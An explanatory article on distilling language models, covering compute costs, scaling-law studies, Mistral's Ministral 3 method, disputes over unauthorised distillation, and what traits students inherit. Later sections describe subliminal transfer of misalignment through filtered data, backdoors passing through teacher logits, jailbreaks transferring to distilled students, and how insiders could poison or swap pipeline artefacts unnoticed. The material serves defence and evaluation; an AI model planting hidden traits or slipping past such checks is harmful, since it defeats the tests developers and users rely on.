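Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token: 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how to change the weights. If the teacher has *N_T* weights and processes each of *D* training tokens once, and the student has *N_S* weights, the laboratory recovers the computation after serving

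$$\frac{2N_T D + 6N_S D}{2N_T - 2N_S}$$

tokens with the student instead of the teacher. Suppose each of the student's 20,000 training steps uses half a million tokens, or 10 billion in total. The teacher needs 8 × 10²¹ operations to write them and the student 4.8 × 10²⁰ to train on them. Every token served afterwards saves 784 billion operations, so the laboratory breaks even after 10.8 billion tokens. A service that handles 10 billion tokens a day would get there in just over a day.

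That assumes the laboratory already has a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper about small models from the French company Mistral, reports that Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. If the laboratory had to pretrain its own model on that many, it would need another 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the break-even point would rise to about 930 billion tokens, or three months of the same traffic.

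The number of operations only roughly predicts the cost in money. Writing text usually costs more per token than reading it, because the model must produce tokens one at a time, and the laboratory also pays for staff and failed runs. The student will also fail at some requests. If it attempts every request and the laboratory then sends a tenth of them to the teacher, the total computation is 12% of what the teacher alone would need, so the saving is about eightfold instead of fiftyfold.

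### Distillation against ordinary training

An 8-billion-parameter model takes the same compute to run whether or not it was trained with a teacher. Laboratories distil because the student may turn out better than a model trained without a teacher for the same training effort.

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested this on models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, which they compared by validation loss. In ordinary training, this loss falls as a model gets more parameters or more tokens, but each further reduction requires a larger increase than the last. A common rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 160 billion for the 8-billion-parameter student. Developers of small models use trillions to get a capable model that is still cheap to run. Distillation might achieve the same with less training.

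They fitted the student's loss with a formula that, in shortened form, is

$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

*L_S* and *L_T* are the losses of the student and teacher, *N_S* is the number of weights in the student, and *D_S* is the number of tokens it trains on. *A*, *B* and the exponents are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor *g* grows as the teacher improves relative to what the student could achieve by ordinary training. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. Past some point the increase is larger than the decrease, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

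The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Two teachers with the same loss should therefore be equally useful, so the laboratory can choose the one that is cheaper to run.

Distillation beat ordinary training when the teacher was suitable and the number of training tokens was modest. Ordinary training always caught up with enough tokens or computation, but it needed more of them for larger students. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds the best model of a given size, while distillation does so only if the teacher is ideal.

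The comparison depends heavily on which computation the laboratory counts. Busbridge and colleagues consider four cases. To apply them to the invented release, suppose that the student learns from the teacher's probabilities on 1 trillion tokens and that the teacher trained on 15 trillion. The last column shows how many tokens the student could have trained on in the ordinary way with the same computation.

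| Costs counted | Operations | Equivalent ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10²² | 1 trillion tokens |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 8.5 × 10²³ | 17.7 trillion tokens |
| Training both models, with the teacher's scores stored for reuse | 3.60 × 10²⁵ | 751 trillion tokens |
| Training both models and running the teacher | 3.68 × 10²⁵ | 768 trillion tokens |

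When Busbridge and colleagues included the teacher's training in the total compute, training a small model directly always gave a better model than distillation. A laboratory that wants one small model and has no teacher should therefore train the small model directly. Distillation makes sense if the teacher already exists, or if the laboratory will also sell access to the teacher or use it to train a family of students.

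Even an existing teacher can take a lot of computation to use. The computation in the second row would allow more ordinary training than Llama 3 received, because the 400-billion-parameter teacher needs almost 17 times as much as the student's own training. A 24-billion-parameter teacher would need only as much as the student's training. When Busbridge and colleagues counted all the computation, the best teacher was slightly larger than the student.

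These results don't settle the case of the invented release. Its teacher is about thirty times larger than any model in the experiments. The experiments also trained students on English web text, using the teacher's full probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broader findings to hold for students trained on text written by the teacher, but they did not test this.

### When a weaker teacher is better

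In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) studied the capacity gap by varying the teacher. They trained 24 teachers in four sizes on between 10 billion and 300 billion tokens, then used each to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. Each student learned both to match its teacher's probabilities and to predict the actual next token, with the two objectives weighted in whatever proportion worked best for that teacher.

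Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the smallest and largest improved the student's accuracy the least over ordinary training. The relative improvement, averaged over 15 benchmarks, was 1.5% with a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher, 4.3% with one the same size as the student, 3.5% with a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These averages fluctuate enough between teachers that a difference of less than a percentage point means little, but the largest teacher clearly had no advantage.

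Some teachers weaker than the student also helped. A 0.7-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens raised the student's accuracy by 1.3%, although it had fewer weights and less training than the student. But the two smallest models trained on 10 billion tokens made the student worse on every measure.

The experiments also give some evidence against the claim that only the teacher's loss matters. A 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 30 billion had similar perplexities of 10.2 and 10.0. On text like the student's training data, they improved the student's perplexity by 3.3% and 3.2%, much as Busbridge and colleagues would predict. On other kinds of text, however, the smaller teacher improved it by 7.6% and the larger one by 5.4%. A laboratory that chooses a teacher by its loss alone could miss a difference that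 users would notice.

*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar ceiling on a teacher's effective strength in on-policy distillation, so the problem isn't limited to students that learn from fixed text.

### How Mistral made Ministral 3

The Ministral 3 models, which Mistral described in January 2026, have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All three descend from Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion. Mistral made each student by pruning, which means cutting parts out of a network, so the students started with weights derived from the parent. The procedure, called Cascade Distillation, runs as follows:

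1. Prune the parent to 14 billion parameters. The program removes the layers whose output is smallest relative to their input, compresses the hidden state and cuts the least active units from the remaining layers.
2. Train the 14-billion-parameter model to match the parent's probabilities on passages of up to 16,384 tokens.
3. Train this model further on passages of up to 262,144 tokens. The result is the finished 14-billion-parameter base model.
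4. Go back to the model from step 2, prune it to 8 billion parameters and repeat the training. Then do the same for 3 billion.

The 24-billion-parameter parent remains the teacher throughout. The loss is forward KL alone, because adding the ordinary loss on the actual next token did not help. Lu and Liu generally found that adding it did help, while Busbridge and colleagues saw no clear difference. Lu and Liu's result may be partly due to many of their teachers being weak. With the weakest teachers, their students did best when the teacher's probabilities made up only 20% of the loss, compared with 60% or more with the strongest.

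Mistral trained the models on between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, against 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In Mistral's own tests, its 8-billion-parameter base model scored 79.3% on general knowledge and 62.6% on mathematics, against 79.4% and 57.6% for the Qwen3 model of the same size. The gap in computation is narrower than the gap in tokens, because running a 24-billion-parameter teacher doubles the computation per token for an 8-billion-parameter student. Training on 3 trillion tokens this way takes as much computation as ordinary training on 6 trillion. That is still a large saving, although it excludes the computation Mistral had already used to train the parent.

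Distillation preserved some abilities better than others. On trivia questions, the parent scored 79.3%, the 8-billion-parameter model 68.1% and the smallest model 59.2%. On mathematics, all three students beat the parent's base model.

Mistral also had a stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3. It tried both teachers in pretraining a 14-billion-parameter student, and the student taught by Mistral Small 3.1 did better on a range of benchmarks, even though Mistral did not count the larger teacher's extra computation against it. Mistral Small 3.1 may have had an advantage if the student started as a pruned copy of it, as the released models did. But the result agrees with the other two studies, which did not use pruning.

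In post-training, where a model learns to follow instructions and hold conversations, the stronger teacher worked better. Mistral used versions of Medium 3 to supply probabilities while the students trained on example answers. A teacher already tuned to human preferences worked better than one trained only on examples, and the advantage remained after the students were preference-tuned themselves. *Ministral 3* plots the pretraining comparison but gives no figures for this one, so it's hard to judge how much the stronger teacher added.

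Mistral used distillation again for its 3-billion-parameter reasoning model because ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions left the model verbose and repetitive, and some of its answers never ended. Training the model to match the output probabilities of Magistral Small 1.2, another Mistral model, reduced the problem.

On this evidence, the hypothetical laboratory should probably use a smaller teacher for any pretraining and use the 400-billion-parameter model only to write answers to prompts. This would also avoid most of the cost of running the large teacher over a trillion tokens.

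### What other developers disclose

Few developers describe their methods in as much detail as Mistral, but Alibaba gives nearly as much for the smaller Qwen3 models. In its 2025 technical report, Alibaba calls its method strong-to-weak distillation. The smaller models first train on answers from larger Qwen3 models and then go through on-policy distillation.

Busbridge and colleagues list further families in which pretraining with a teacher produced better models than ordinary pretraining, including Google's Gemma and Gemini, NVIDIA's Minitron and Apple's own models. They also cite one group that got worse models from distillation. None of the developers who used distillation had reported how they took total computation into account when choosing the teacher's size, a choice the scaling laws are meant to inform.

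Google has disclosed less about its more recent small models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Flash as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", and the company's card for *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) uses the same wording. Neither card mentions distillation. The phrase could mean that the smaller model learned from the larger one's outputs, started with some of its weights, or shares its design and training data. Google distilled earlier Gemini models, so distillation is plausible here too, but it is unconfirmed.

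Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that leading laboratories "routinely distill their own models" to make cheaper versions for customers. This general remark doesn't identify any Claude model as distilled, and it can't show how OpenAI made a particular small model.

A model's price and speed don't show whether it was distilled from a larger one, so they can't replace disclosure by its developer. In March 2026 Google listed output prices per million tokens of $1.50 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, $2 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and $5 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. A small model trained from scratch, or a larger one that uses few of its weights at a time, could be just as cheap. Companies also set prices for commercial reasons.

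### Distillation without permission

A company that trains on a rival's outputs benefits from a teacher model that somebody else paid to train. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 30 September OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts since July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected similar charges from the US government, arguing that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot attributed its Kimi K3 model's performance to original changes in architecture, as The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation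 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI linked a core group in the July campaign to Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. The surge in requests that OpenAI recorded on 24 and 25 July also came more than a week after Kimi K3's release, so those requests can't have helped to train that version. In October The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for newer models. Nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support that report, as IBTimes UK notes in *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The size of the benefit is also disputed. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models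 had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, as The Straits Times reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

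## What a student inherits from its teacher, and what it loses

A laboratory that distils its own model has usually tested the teacher already. Reusing those results would save time and money, but they may not hold for the student. The student is a separate network trained on only a sample of the teacher's output, so it can lack things the teacher had. It can also end up with traits the laboratory thought it had removed. As a precaution, laboratories usually filter the teacher's text before training, deleting wrong answers and anything offensive or dangerous. But a filter can only delete what a person or program recognises, and some traits pass to the student through text in which nobody can detect them.

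### Lists of numbers that carry a preference

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated this with a harmless trait that is easy to measure, a fondness for owls. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They gave a language model a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it that it loved owls. This was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher write sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
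3. They discarded every answer that broke a strict format, which left only numbers and punctuation.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the owl prompt. This was the student.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

The student named owls substantially more often than the original model did. It also did so more often than a control student trained on numbers that the same model generated without the owl prompt, so training on numbers alone can't explain the result. The experiment also worked with several other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

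The same method transmitted misalignment. One teacher had been fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and Cloud and colleagues kept only the solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on these solutions still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

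Cloud and colleagues checked whether their filters had missed signs of the hidden traits by having language models search the data and by reading many examples themselves. Neither method reliably detected the traits. Changing the student's base model, the model it starts from, gave stronger evidence that poor filtering was not the cause. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers contained a disguised reference to owls, a different model should have been able to pick it up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did transmit preferences to each other, which Cloud and colleagues think is because both descend from the same checkpoint. A model's name is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether it shares a starting point with another.

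### How large the effect is and when it disappears

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) repeated the number experiment on models anyone can download. Each student trained on 10,000 filtered answers, then answered 50 questions 100 times each. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% with Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, and even more often with some other prompts. Other cases showed no effect, including dolphins on the same model and every preference tested on Llama 3.1.

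The result depended heavily on a training setting. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights *W*₀ and learns a small correction to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank *r* limits how complex the correction can be, and *α* sets its strength. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, *B* and *A* at rank 8 contain 65,536 numbers in total, compared with 16.8 million in the table. In the wolf experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights directly.

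It also depended on the system prompt. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned a wolf, at the rank that worked best when training and testing used the same prompt.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

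The student in the last row mentioned wolves in nearly every answer under one prompt and almost never under another. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, which is reassuring to a laboratory worried about accidental transfer, but this dependence on the prompt also means that a test can miss a trait the student has inherited. A tester who left out the system prompt would have measured 12.9% for the first student, not far above the original 8.9%, and might have approved a model that mentions wolves half the time with its usual prompt.

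Transfer may not always depend on LoRA. In October, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reported transfer without LoRA in models that had been pretrained but not yet trained to hold conversations. Cloud and colleagues also got their most reliable results on OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them.

### Why a shared starting point matters

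Cloud and colleagues proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. A simplified version of the argument uses squared error as the loss.

Suppose the teacher's training changes the shared starting weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let *J* be a table that gives the effect of each weight on each output for the number prompts. The teacher's outputs on those prompts now differ from the student's by about *J*Δ_T. With a step size *η*, gradient descent on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

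$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

To see whether this step points the same way as the teacher's, multiply the two changes entry by entry and add up the products:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. If the teacher's training changed its answers to the number prompts at all, the student moves at least slightly in the teacher's direction.

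Suppose a toy network has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, both equal to 1. Its output on a number prompt is 2*w*₁ + *w*₂, which equals 3, and its logit for "owl" is *w*₁. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *w*₁ to 1.1, which also raises its number output to 3.2. The student still has the original weights, so its output is 0.2 below the teacher's. One training step toward the teacher's output, with a step size of 0.1, changes the student's weights to 1.04 and 1.02. Its "owl" logit therefore rises from 1 to 1.04, although it has trained only on numbers.

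Now suppose a different network computes the number output in the same way but computes its "owl" logit as *w*₁ − 3*w*₂. The same training step would lower that logit by 0.02. Training on the numbers changes the weights of both networks by the same amount, but the effect on the "owl" logit differs because each network computes that logit from its weights differently.

The proof covers a single small step and does not establish how large the movement is. It also fits the owl experiment imperfectly, because that teacher got its preference from a prompt. Its weights were the same as the student's, so Δ_T was zero. The argument applies more directly to a fine-tuned teacher, such as the one trained on insecure code.

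Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits without training on any images of digits or on the teacher's scores for the ten digits. This goes further than the 2015 experiment, in which the student recognised threes without having seen any, but had trained on the other digits.

### Three explanations from 2026

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain how a prompt can have the same effect as a change in weights. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's hidden states to shift its behaviour. To get a vector for loving cats, they ran the model with a prompt about loving cats and again with a neutral prompt, then averaged the difference between the hidden states. Adding this vector without any prompt reproduced much of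 the cat prompt's effect.

They then tested whether the vector carries the preference from teacher to student. When they removed it from the teacher's hidden states but kept the cat prompt, the teacher's numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. When they added it to a model with no cat prompt, that model's numbers transmitted the preference. Training also shifted the student's hidden states in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's new preference.

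The explanation predicts which traits a student will inherit. Across 16 animals, students generally picked up preferences for those whose vectors could steer the original model, with a correlation of 0.75 on Qwen. They learned no preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, whose vectors couldn't steer the model.

Adding the cat vector makes a model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which digits the model writes, in ways unrelated to cats. Filtering removes any mention of cats and leaves the digits. The student can match the digits by learning the vector, which also makes it talk about cats. In another model, the cat vector would have different side effects. When Blank and colleagues applied vectors from OLMo to numbers written by another model, Qwen, the numbers became harder for OLMo to predict.

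Part of the cat preference remained after the researchers undid the shift, and the effect was much weaker in Gemma, a family of models from Google. The effect appeared only with LoRA and with optimisers that adjust the step size separately for each weight. The researchers could not fully explain why the optimiser mattered.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network when generating the training data. Such a network maps a prompt about lions to one pattern of digits and a prompt about tigers to another, and the two patterns need not be similar. A student with the same weights has the same arbitrary mapping, so it can recover the animal from the digits. This account fits the observation that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal.

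Two explanations place the signal in specific tokens in the text. In the first, as Blank and colleagues summarise it, Zur and colleagues claim that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so that raising the probability of one also raises that of the other. Schrodi and colleagues then showed that transfer continues without the entangled tokens, and traced it to a small number of positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. According to Nief and colleagues, excluding those positions from training eliminates the effect.

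These explanations mostly concern different parts of the process. The signal appears in the data at Schrodi's positions, and the student learns the steering vector from it. The random-network account explains why the connection between the two looks arbitrary. In all three, the signal lies in how a particular model happens to connect a trait to unrelated tokens, so even a better reader is unlikely to spot it. They also suggest that transfer between unrelated models should be weak, but newer evidence conflicts with this.

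### Choosing a base model for the student

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied what teacher and student had in common and found that transfer did not require the same starting weights, pretraining data, data order, size or architecture. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when both models derive from the same model, but cites an experiment in which it occurred between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. A shared starting point therefore seems helpful but not essential for transfer.

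If the student shares its teacher's base model, the laboratory should assume that any of the teacher's traits may pass to the student, even if the text looks clean. This applies to DeepSeek's method of merging experts trained from the same kind of base model as the student. It may also apply to pruned models such as Ministral 3, which keep some of their parent's weights, although these experiments did not test pruning. The laboratory can reduce the risk by generating the data with an unrelated model. It can also copy the control from the owl experiment by training a second student on text from a teacher without the suspected trait. If the student learns by fine-tuning on text, this takes far less computation than on-policy distillation would.

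In the invented release, the 400-billion-parameter teacher and 8-billion-parameter student have different shapes, so they can't share starting weights. That lowers the risk but no longer justifies skipping the tests. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations used tens of thousands of examples. The laboratory's 10 billion tokens would make about 10 million 1,000-token answers on a wide range of subjects, so a shortage of data is unlikely to protect the student. Finding out later whether two models are related also requires a record of which model wrote each answer.

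Filtering is still worth doing because a student of any base model can learn insults or bad advice that appear openly in its training text, and a filter can remove them.

### Benchmark knowledge passed, and a backdoor mostly didn't

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared two hidden properties in the same set-up. Some teachers had trained on benchmark questions. Others had a backdoor that made them refuse at least 98.5% of requests containing a trigger. Each student trained on 3,000 examples of either number sequences or answers to ordinary questions, learning from either the teacher's sampled text or its logits.

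The benchmarks were GPQA, which has hard science questions, and ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions. Changes are in percentage points relative to the untrained students, averaged over two Qwen and two Gemma students. Refusal rates are also averaged over four triggers. The untrained students refused 2.2% of requests with a trigger.

| What the student trained on | Change on GPQA | Change on ARC-Challenge | Refusals with a trigger |
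|---|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, text only | +3.2 | +2.4 | 2.1% |
| Number sequences, logits | +1.9 | +1.9 | 9.9% |
| Ordinary answers, text only | +4.8 | +3.2 | 1.3% |
| Ordinary answers, logits | +4.8 | +2.5 | 31.0% |

The GPQA teachers had trained on a set that included the test questions, so a student's gain on GPQA would reflect contamination rather than a better grasp of science. The test also has only 198 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 3 points. The smallest Qwen student gained 3.5 points when it learned from numbers written by a benchmark-trained teacher, but it also gained 2.0 points when the teacher had no benchmark training, a difference of three questions.

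ARC-Challenge provides better evidence because it has over a thousand test questions and the teachers had not trained on them. The same student scored 56.3% after training on numbers from the benchmark-trained teacher and 47.4% after training on numbers from the ordinary one. That student had 0.6 billion parameters and its teacher 1.7 billion, so they didn't share starting weights either. The Gemma students hardly changed on this test, but their teacher had no improvement to pass on, since its own score fell slightly after benchmark training, from 89.4% to 88.6%.

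A laboratory that checks its training text for benchmark questions could therefore still publish an inflated score, because the contamination happened one model earlier.

The backdoor barely transferred through sampled text. But one Gemma student trained on the teacher's logits for ordinary answers refused 85.5% of requests containing the trigger that transferred best, although it had never trained on an example of the backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the teacher's distribution the student sees. If a teacher had a 0.1% chance of starting an ordinary answer with a refusal, about three of 3,000 sampled answers would start with one, but the logits would include that 0.1% probability at the start of every answer.

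Fine-tuning on text thus seems safer than logit matching if the laboratory doubts its teacher. But most of the experiments ran only once, with small models, and none used on-policy distillation. Like logit matching, that method gives the student access to the teacher's scores, so it may not block backdoors. Earlier researchers have shown that some backdoors can survive even training on text alone.

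The students that inherited the backdoor worded their refusals differently from the sentence planted in the teacher. None of their answers contained that exact sentence, not even those of the student that refused 85.5% of the time, so searching for it would have missed the backdoor in all of them.

### Calibration and rare knowledge

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Distillation can make a student poorly calibrated, depending on how the training text is chosen. Suppose a teacher gives one answer to a type of question 60% probability and another 40%, and each answer is correct at that rate. If the teacher always writes its most likely token, the stored text contains only the first answer. A student that fits this text perfectly will give that answer nearly 100% probability and still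 be wrong 40% of the time. Sampling the teacher's answers at a temperature of 1 would preserve the proportions, but discarding wrong answers distorts them again.

On-policy students also become more confident in their predictions. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the student was highly uncertain about the next token far less often than its teacher. Some of that uncertainty concerns only phrasing, so the difference doesn't measure calibration directly, but it does mean that the teacher's calibration results no longer apply to the student.

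A small student can also copy confidence that its own knowledge doesn't justify. In Mistral's tests, the smallest student scored about 20 points below its parent on trivia questions. If the parent's confidence matched its accuracy and the student answered just as confidently, the student would be overconfident by about 20 points. Mistral did not report testing the student for overconfidence.

The trivia scores are also the clearest measurement of lost knowledge, since the same students beat the parent's base model at mathematics. Thousands of training examples may use the same method of calculation, while an obscure fact may not appear in any. A fact that comes up in one answer in 50 million has an 82% chance of being absent from the laboratory's 10 million answers. The student may have learned the fact in its own pretraining, but the losses outside the taught skills in Xie and colleagues'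 tests suggest that fine-tuning can weaken such knowledge.

Training on reasoning traces, the steps a teacher writes before its answer, also helps unevenly. *When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025) found that it helped mostly with open-ended tasks and problems that need a lot of reasoning. It helped much less or inconsistently on general multiple-choice tests, and small models often struggled to learn from large teachers' reasoning. A laboratory that sees a large improvement in mathematics could wrongly expect similar gains on other tasks.

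### Refusals and robustness

A teacher's refusals reach the student only if the training data contains some. A laboratory that collects solutions to programming problems has little reason to include dangerous requests, and a filter that keeps only correct solutions removes any refusals. In the backdoor experiment, the teachers refused almost every request with a trigger, while students trained on their ordinary answers refused 1.3% of such requests. Like the backdoor, ordinary safety training makes a model refuse only certain requests, and a student can't copy responses to requests missing from its training data. However, these rates can't be applied to safety training, because dangerous requests are much more varied than a single trigger and many students have had safety training of their own.

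Even a student that refuses the same requests as its teacher may be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), cited by Mansurov and colleagues, found that jailbreaks transferred more easily between models with similar internal representations, and that distillation on harmless data increased the transfer. A jailbreak that works on the teacher is therefore more likely than usual to work on the student. If the laboratory publishes the student's weights, attackers could also develop jailbreaks on their own copy of the student and then try the best ones on the teacher.

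### Cyber skills without the safeguards

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post of 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of student models that learned programming and defensive cybersecurity from a stronger model. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. One version learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see. The other also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI wanted to know how much cyber capability the traces added, because skills learned from harmless work, such as finding a flaw to repair it, can also help an attacker.

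OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that, after the first round of fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better than the one trained on summaries. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the student trained on summaries did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies the further training as reinforcement learning and is a little more favourable to the traces, reporting that their advantage lasted at "higher inference budgets".

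OpenAI takes the results as a sign that hiding its models' reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capability. This seems fair for an attacker who can afford a lot of computation. But the student trained on summaries did better in some of the comparisons, so hiding the reasoning is only a partial defence. OpenAI also ran the study itself and has a commercial reason to keep its models' reasoning from rivals.

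The post also points out that a student can learn a teacher's capabilities without the safeguards that govern their use. This applies to any laboratory, including one that distils its own model. Some safeguards are outside the teacher's weights. OpenAI, for example, also uses separate programs to screen requests and answers, and investigates suspicious accounts. Training on the teacher's output can't reproduce these measures, so a student that somebody downloads and runs alone has only the safeguards in its own weights.

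A teacher's safety results therefore can't replace tests of the student. In the invented release, the laboratory would have to run the full set of tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, using the system prompt that will ship. Comparing the results with the teacher's would show what was lost in distillation. The laboratory should also run the same tests on the pretrained model the student started from, to see what distillation added.

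## Where an unauthorised change can enter

The laboratory's test results apply to the release only if nobody changes the files after the tests. A change before the tests can do as much harm, because the student learns from whatever the pipeline gives it. The table follows the invented release from the teacher to the running service. A digest is a checksum that in practice changes if any bit of the file changes. Replay means re-running part of the training from recorded inputs to check whether it produces the recorded weights.

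| Artefact | What a change would alter | What could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher checkpoint | Every answer and probability the student learns from | Comparing its digest with the approved one before the teacher writes anything |
| Prompts | The subjects and kinds of request the student practises on | Digest of the prompt set; a count of prompts by subject and source |
| Teacher outputs | What the student learns to write | Digest taken as soon as the answers are saved; scoring a sample with the teacher |
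| Data filter | Which answers reach the student | Digest of the filter's code; planted bad examples that it should catch |
| Student's starting weights | Everything the student can do before distillation, including any backdoor | Digest from the supplier; tests of behaviour before training |
| Intermediate checkpoints | All later training that resumes from them | Digest at each save; replay from the previous checkpoint |
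| Quantised file | The model that users run, while the 16-bit original stays clean | Repeating the conversion with the recorded settings; tests of the 4-bit file |
| Tokenizer and chat template | The input that the model receives | Digests of every file in the bundle; running fixed texts through both and comparing the results |
| Serving configuration | The system prompt, the default temperature and which weights the server loads | Comparing the live settings with the approved ones; fixed test requests to the live service |

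The earlier a change enters, the more it affects. Replacing the teacher would affect all 10 million stored answers and every checkpoint trained on them, whereas a change to the 4-bit file affects only that file. If somebody alters the checkpoint from step 12,000 and training resumes from it, the released weights from step 18,000 will be derived from the altered ones. Altering the checkpoint from step 20,000 would not affect the release, because the team didn't choose that checkpoint for release.

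Banerjee and Aarne proposed planting bad examples to test the filter. If the examples get through, somebody may have replaced or weakened the filter. The laboratory has to keep the examples secret, since anyone who knew them could alter the filter to catch those and little else. Scoring the stored answers works because the teacher often assigns a low probability to text from another author. It would be much less useful against answers that the teacher wrote under a hidden instruction, as in the owl experiment.

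The small files need checking as carefully as the weights. According to Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI*, the security firm HiddenLayer found a repository that impersonated an OpenAI release and carried malicious code in the files around the weights, which a check of the weights alone would have missed. Two changes can also work together. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the model, so tests with the approved prompt might never activate the backdoor.

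### Replacing, editing and poisoning

In a replacement, someone puts a different file in place of the approved one. The laboratory can detect this by comparing the file's digest with the one recorded at approval. It has to repeat the comparison wherever it copies the file, including on the serving machines, because someone could swap the file there after a correct upload.

In a direct edit, somebody changes some of the numbers in the approved file. The same comparison works for a finished file, even if only one bit differs. It works less well during training, because the training program changes the weights at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with. If somebody edits the checkpoint from step 12,000 before the laboratory records its digest, the record will match the edited weights, and the laboratory would have to replay the steps since the previous checkpoint to detect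 the edit. The weights in the 4-bit file should differ from the 16-bit ones, so the laboratory has to repeat the conversion to find out whether they differ in the right way.

In poisoning, somebody adds bad examples to the data, and the authorised training run then trains the student on them. Suppose an insider slips altered answers into the teacher's outputs before the laboratory records the dataset. The approved program trains on this dataset and saves a checkpoint, and the reviewers test it, approve it and record its digest. Every later file check will correctly pass, because even a perfect check can establish only that two files are identical, and these files are the ones the reviewers approved. The laboratory has no clean student to compare with, because it never trained one.

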